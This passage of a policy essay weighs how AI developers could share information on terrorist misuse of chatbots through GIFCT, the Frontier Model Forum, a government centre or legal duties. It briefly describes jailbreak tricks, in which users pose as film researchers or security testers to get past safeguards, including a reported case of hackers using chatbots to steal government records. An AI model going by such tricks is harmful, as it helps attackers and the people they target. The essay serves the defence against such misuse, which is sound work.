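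On 7 December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The company said that it did not have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. The distinction is partly fair, because a therapist has met the patient, is trained to assess them and sees a few dozen people, not hundreds of millions. But by the time OpenAI made its decision in June 2025, its employees had read one particular user's words and were discussing that user. This put the company in a position much closer to a therapist's than its total number of users suggests.

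OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times. This supports its argument that the chatbot did not assist her, but it also helps the plaintiffs, because so many refusals to one person are a warning sign in themselves. How strong a sign depends on how many came before the ban and how many on the second account.

Outsiders may soon be able to judge more of this for themselves. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal the quoted conversations in full and allowed the parties to black out only references to third parties and guidance on making weapons. OpenAI had relied partly on the Stored Communications Act, the US law that limits what companies may disclose, but the judge found it had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. Her ruling was about sealing court papers, so it does not settle whether the act applies, but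 it makes the act a less convincing reason for a developer to stay silent. The complete logs remain out of public view while the parties argue over them.

A ruling against OpenAI could change how companies look for threats as well as how often they report them. The case against OpenAI is strong largely because its software flagged the account and its staff read the posts. Like the EU's reporting duties, a duty that depended on what a developer knew would most burden the developers that look for threats, and it would give other developers a reason not to look.

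## Should AI developers join the existing arrangements or have their own?

The lawsuits against OpenAI are about what one company should have done with the information it had. AI developers also have to decide whether to pool their information, and through which body. The largest American developers have already joined several of these bodies.

### Who has joined what

OpenAI and Anthropic, along with Discord and Vimeo, signed the Christchurch Call at a summit in Paris in November 2023. Signing commits them to little. Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* pointed out that companies and governments that sign have virtually no reporting requirements. The Call's original promises also concern uploads and livestreams, which have little to do with chatbots.

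GIFCT asks more of its members. Anthropic joined in 2025 and sent a speaker to the panel on current threats at GIFCT's *2025 Annual Member Forum* (2025). Google, Meta and Microsoft already belonged because of their platforms. In September 2026, GIFCT's list of members did not include OpenAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Character.AI or Hugging Face, a site where many developers publish open-weight models. GIFCT's *News & Updates* has not announced since then that OpenAI has joined, but GIFCT does not announce every new member.

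| Developer | GIFCT member | Connected or connecting to the hash database, end of 2025 | Frontier Model Forum member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Only through Twitch | Yes |
| Anthropic | Since 2025 | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Not listed in September 2026 | No | Yes |
| Mistral | Not listed in September 2026 | No | No |

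A company can join GIFCT without sharing hashes, as Anthropic has done. Anthropic may not have connected to the hash database because hashes catch so little in a conversation. Google, Meta and Microsoft are connected, but GIFCT's list of connected services doesn't show whether their chatbots check uploads against the database or only their platforms do.

The last column refers to an industry body that the leading AI developers set up in 2023 to work on the safety of their most capable models. Five of its six members also belong to GIFCT, so most of the big companies mainly need to decide what information to send to each body rather than which one to join.

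Mistral instead joined the EU Internet Forum, according to Goldstein Report's *EU Internet Forum welcomes new members*. Others have good reason to want it as a member, because two of its models ranked near the bottom of Tech Against Terrorism's July benchmark.

### Fuller membership of GIFCT

GIFCT's supporters can argue that it already has most of what a new body would have to build: analysts who study terrorist groups, a confidentiality agreement, a human rights policy and working relations with governments. Its members also include platforms, which matters because someone who writes a manifesto with a chatbot will probably post it on social media or a file-sharing site, and a body made up only of AI developers would not see the post.

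*Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) is the most developed version of this idea. It was published on 21 August 2026 on the website of GIFCT's research arm, GNET, as the author's own view. It proposes a "dedicated threat intelligence pipeline for terrorist AI exploitation", possibly inside GIFCT. The pipeline would copy the cycle used by information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), through which companies from one industry pool warnings, mostly about cyber attacks. The centre collects reports, checks them and sends the results back out.

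For example, a developer might notice that users get past its safeguards by posing as researchers for a film. It would send a description of the trick to the pipeline, where analysts would test the trick on other companies' models and look for signs that extremists are using it. They would then send the checked description to other developers, and to platforms if the resulting content was likely to appear there. Heath wants the pipeline to cover such tricks, known as jailbreaks, and "model misuse signatures", the recurring traces that a kind of misuse leaves. Platforms, developers and governments would contribute.

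Heath's case rests on the fact that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a framework for the gravest risks from their models, but none of the frameworks treats terrorism as a separate risk area. OpenAI's mentions terrorists only as people who might seek chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Heath also wants specialists to regularly attack the models as terrorists would, because the two academic tests of this kind, with 2,250 and 3,840 requests, were one-off studies. Both found that safeguards failed at meaningful rates.

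Heath runs a start-up that works on this kind of testing and has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, so Heath knows the work and could gain from more of it. The proposal leaves open who would pay for the pipeline, who would audit it and how much of the companies' raw material governments would see.

The main objection to putting the pipeline in GIFCT is that four of the five companies on its board either build competing AI models or belong to a company that does. Anthropic would be reporting the weaknesses of its models to an organisation that its competitors run. The pipeline would need strict limits on what board companies could see, which GIFCT has never needed for hashes. It would also need money, and GIFCT has little to spare.

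GIFCT's criteria also fit AI developers awkwardly. GIFCT asks members to publish numbers of takedowns, but a chatbot company takes down very little. The public would learn more from figures on refused requests, banned accounts and reports to the police.

### A channel run by AI developers

AI developers already have their own channel. In March 2025, all the member firms of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about risks specific to the most advanced models, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Meserole (2026), the forum's executive director, told a US congressional subcommittee that the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This is the only existing exchange that includes OpenAI.

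Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information that the agreement covers. The last column applies them to terrorism.

| Category | What it covers | Would it cover terrorist misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks and other flaws in a model's safeguards | Yes, if the user needed a trick to get the answer |
| Threats | Attempts to break into a model or manipulate it | Mostly not, because a terrorist usually wants to use the model, not attack it |
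| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyber attacks | Only for the gravest plots |

The agreement would cover a jailbreak that produces a plan for a car bombing, but it might not cover a request for such a plan that the model answered without a jailbreak. It also would not cover a pattern such as teenagers returning night after night to talk about an earlier massacre. The members could fix this by adding a category for conventional attacks, which would be far quicker than setting up a new organisation.

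The channel also seems to work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have exchanged information on security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They have also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance for biology and cybersecurity questions whose answers can be put to harmless or dangerous use. The same method would suit questions about explosives or surveillance. The organisation says its arrangements keep the exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Antitrust law has also worried GIFCT's members.

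The main objection to the Frontier Model Forum's agreement is its secrecy. The update gives no figures for how much members shared or what they changed as a result. In *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a GreaterWrong commenter noted that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how members enforce it. GIFCT at least publishes its inclusion rules, reports how many hashes it holds and has outside advisers who criticize it publicly.

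The channel is also small, with six members, all American companies. The organisation plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of frontier models, and to build further channels to governments. That might bring in Mistral, but it would do little for a start-up that adapts someone else's open-weight model. The members also seem very unlikely to send their newest jailbreaks to DeepSeek, although Boko Haram has reportedly used DeepSeek's models too.

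### A government-linked centre

Intelligence agencies have information about terrorist groups that no company has, but they can't see the conversations that companies can. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* observed that no agency, company or research institution has a complete picture of how terrorist organisations use AI. A centre that connected agencies and companies could fill in more of that picture than either of the industry bodies.

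The US government promised something similar in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan called on the Department of Homeland Security, the White House's cyber director and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to set up an AI-ISAC for sharing "AI-security threat information", according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026 an official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said the AI-ISAC was still the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and had no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). It appears not to have opened since.

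The US government has instead set up other bodies, also for cybersecurity. In July 2026 it started a group in which AI developers and operators of essential services share information about software vulnerabilities that AI has found. Developers of open-source models take part, according to *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (Claims Journal, 2026). In October President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society (Geller, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026). A month later CISA was still missing from public discussion of the task force, and experts said the group could struggle without it (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026).

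The task force met on 12 November and discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered cyber attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). None of these bodies exists to address terrorist misuse of chatbots. Even for cyber attacks, IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the existing information sharing and analysis centres instead of creating another.

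Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, proposes a more ambitious design, an AI Threat Fusion Center modelled partly on the US National Counterterrorism Center. Intelligence analysts and company staff with security clearances would share classified information with each other. Companies would contribute suspicious patterns, high-risk prompts and outputs, and findings about what their models can do, but no identifiable user logs. The government could not use the shared data for law enforcement or to punish a company. Companies that took part in good faith would have some protection from liability. The centre itself would pool anonymised data to reduce antitrust problems.

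Hersman concedes several practical difficulties. Security clearances take a long time and would go only to US citizens. Export control law can make it a crime to share weapons-related findings, so a company may be safer not sharing them. The centre would also start with biological risks, whereas most of the known terrorist cases involve guns, knives and ordinary explosives.

The main objection is that companies and users would have to trust the government to respect the limits. On 12 June 2026, the government forced Anthropic to take down its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing a jailbreak that the company called narrow, and access returned on 30 June. A developer that remembers this will hesitate to tell officials about its next jailbreak. Companies also have reason to doubt that they would get legal protection. FDD's *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026) recounts that the Department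 of Homeland Security dismantled a council for talks with industry in March 2025. The replacement lacks the liability protection that companies valued most, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

Other advocates of closer cooperation want far fewer limits than Hersman does. Breaking Defense's opinion article *Overlooking the obvious* (2026) urges AI companies to help police and intelligence agencies identify accounts used for illicit activities, even if the conversations don't immediately break the company's terms. This might reveal a plot early, but it would also turn lawful, private conversations into leads for intelligence agencies. In the United States, it could also make the company's search count as a government search.

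### A legal duty

All the designs so far are voluntary. X left GIFCT without penalty, and a developer that never joins can sell a model with poor safeguards to anyone. A law would also apply to companies that don't volunteer and could set the same minimum standard for every company.

A law could impose duties other than reporting users. It could require developers to test whether their models would help with terrorist attacks, to publish figures on misuse, or to tell a regulator when someone has used a model in an attack. The European Union is best placed to try this. Of the institutions Heath reviews, only the EU's AI Office has real power to enforce rules on developers, including by demanding access to models and imposing large fines. But the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't list terrorism as a distinct risk. Adding it would be a smaller step than passing a new law.

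In the United States, the proposed Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act would require intelligence officials to report to Congress every year for six years, but would place no duties on developers.

The main objection to a legal duty is that it produces reports, which are only part of what developers need. In slides for a US government workshop, the Frontier Model Forum described incident reporting as typically one-way, from industry to an authority, after the event and within a fixed period. A report about a jailbreak of one company's model doesn't help other companies unless the authority passes on the lesson. Duties to test and publish would at least fall on every developer, not mainly on those that look for misuse.

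### The designs compared

| | Fuller GIFCT membership | Developers' own channel | Government-linked centre | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is shared | Hashes, links and bulletins; misuse patterns if Heath's pipeline is built | Jailbreaks, threats to models and dangerous capabilities | Software vulnerabilities now; classified intelligence under Hersman's plan | Whatever the law specifies |
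| Who may see it | Member companies, with some information for governments | Six companies, with others perhaps to follow | Cleared staff at companies and agencies | The regulator, and the public if the law says so |
| Protection of users | Good for hashes, unsettled for threat indicators | Hard to judge without the agreement | Depends on the limits holding | Set in law and open to challenge in court |
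| Small and open-weight developers | Can join and get free advice, but pay dues | Mostly outside | Some in the cyber group, few likely to get clearances | Covered, but the cost weighs most on small companies |
| Outside audit | Advisers, but no standing audit of the hashes | None visible | Possible, but largely secret | By the regulator and the courts |

The developers' channel looks like the best place to start sharing misuse patterns, because it already handles jailbreaks, OpenAI belongs to it, and its members would only need to widen its scope. GIFCT is better for information that also concerns platforms, such as new propaganda, links and what is known about an attacker's online activity. Five companies belong to both bodies, so an agreement to pass on descriptions without user data would probably achieve most of what Heath wants without a new institution.

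A legal duty to publish figures would make up for the secrecy of the developers' channel, and it could apply whichever body the companies used. A government centre for terrorist misuse would be more useful if it mainly sent information to companies, such as a warning that a group is training its members in a new technique. The centre could send such warnings without access to anyone's conversations.

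Open-weight developers mainly need tests and tools they can use before release, and the open-source safety consortium ROOST could help distribute them. ROOST's *Partnerships* lists Hugging Face as a partner, along with Common Crawl, whose collections of web pages many developers use for training. Open distribution suits classifiers and software for reviewers, but not jailbreaks that still work.

### The case against any extension

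A sceptic would leave things roughly as they are. Nobody has shown that AI makes terrorist attacks more frequent or deadlier, and nobody has measured how much platforms achieved by sharing hashes. A GNET analysis from June 2026 found that extremists still use AI much less skilfully and widely than cybercriminals do. New channels could therefore reduce ordinary users' privacy while adding very little safety. Douek's worry about cooperation spreading from one kind of content to the next also applies here, since a list of jailbreaks for bomb-making could expand within five years to include suspicious political questions.

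This is a strong argument against sharing accounts or conversations, but a weaker one against sharing jailbreaks. The same GNET analysis describes a small group of relatively unskilled hackers who stole hundreds of millions of Mexican government records with the help of Claude and ChatGPT. They got past the safeguards by posing as security testers. A similar trick worked in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, so extremists can use it too. A developer that fixes the weakness protects itself against both groups, however few extremists there are.

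Sceptics and alarmed researchers both have only incomplete evidence. If developers regularly published totals of terrorist misuse, the sceptics might turn out to be right, and companies could then drop the more intrusive plans.

### Which safeguards carry over

Several rules from the platforms' arrangements would work for AI developers with little change. Each company should decide for itself what to do with a warning. A person should review each entry before it is shared and again before anyone acts on it. Entries need labels from a common list, a deletion date and a way to send corrections. It would also be worth copying Lantern's rule that companies disclose any government attempt to gain access, and GIFCT's requirement that its board answer the outside advisers' recommendations.

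The most important safeguard in hash sharing is that a company that finds a match can check the first company's judgment against its own copy of the video. That check isn't possible when one AI developer warns another about a user because of a private conversation. The second developer has to trust a competitor's reading of a conversation it will never see, or search the user's other conversations for confirmation. Account warnings should therefore be limited to credible preparation for violence. A warning should justify reviewing only what the second developer's own systems have already flagged, and it should lapse if that review finds nothing.

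Developers also need a rule about what they may share from private conversations. People who post propaganda want others to see it, but a chatbot user may have expected privacy. By default, the developer should share a description in its own words, or an invented prompt that reproduces the weakness. It should share the user's actual words only in an emergency or under a legal order. Hersman's list of what companies would contribute excludes identifiable logs but includes high-risk prompts, and a prompt can identify someone without naming them, for instance by describing a school and a grudge.

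AI developers also have to notify users differently. People can usually see that a platform has removed their post and can appeal, but they cannot see that a developer has shared a warning based on their conversation, and may later lose an account elsewhere without learning why. Developers could tell them after a fixed period unless the police showed that this would endanger an investigation.

Auditors face a similar problem, because outsiders can't collect private chats as they can public posts. An auditor would have to work inside the company, and opening each conversation would further intrude on users' privacy. The auditor could sample only conversations that staff had already read, including some they decided not to share, because auditing only the shared cases would miss warnings the company should have sent.
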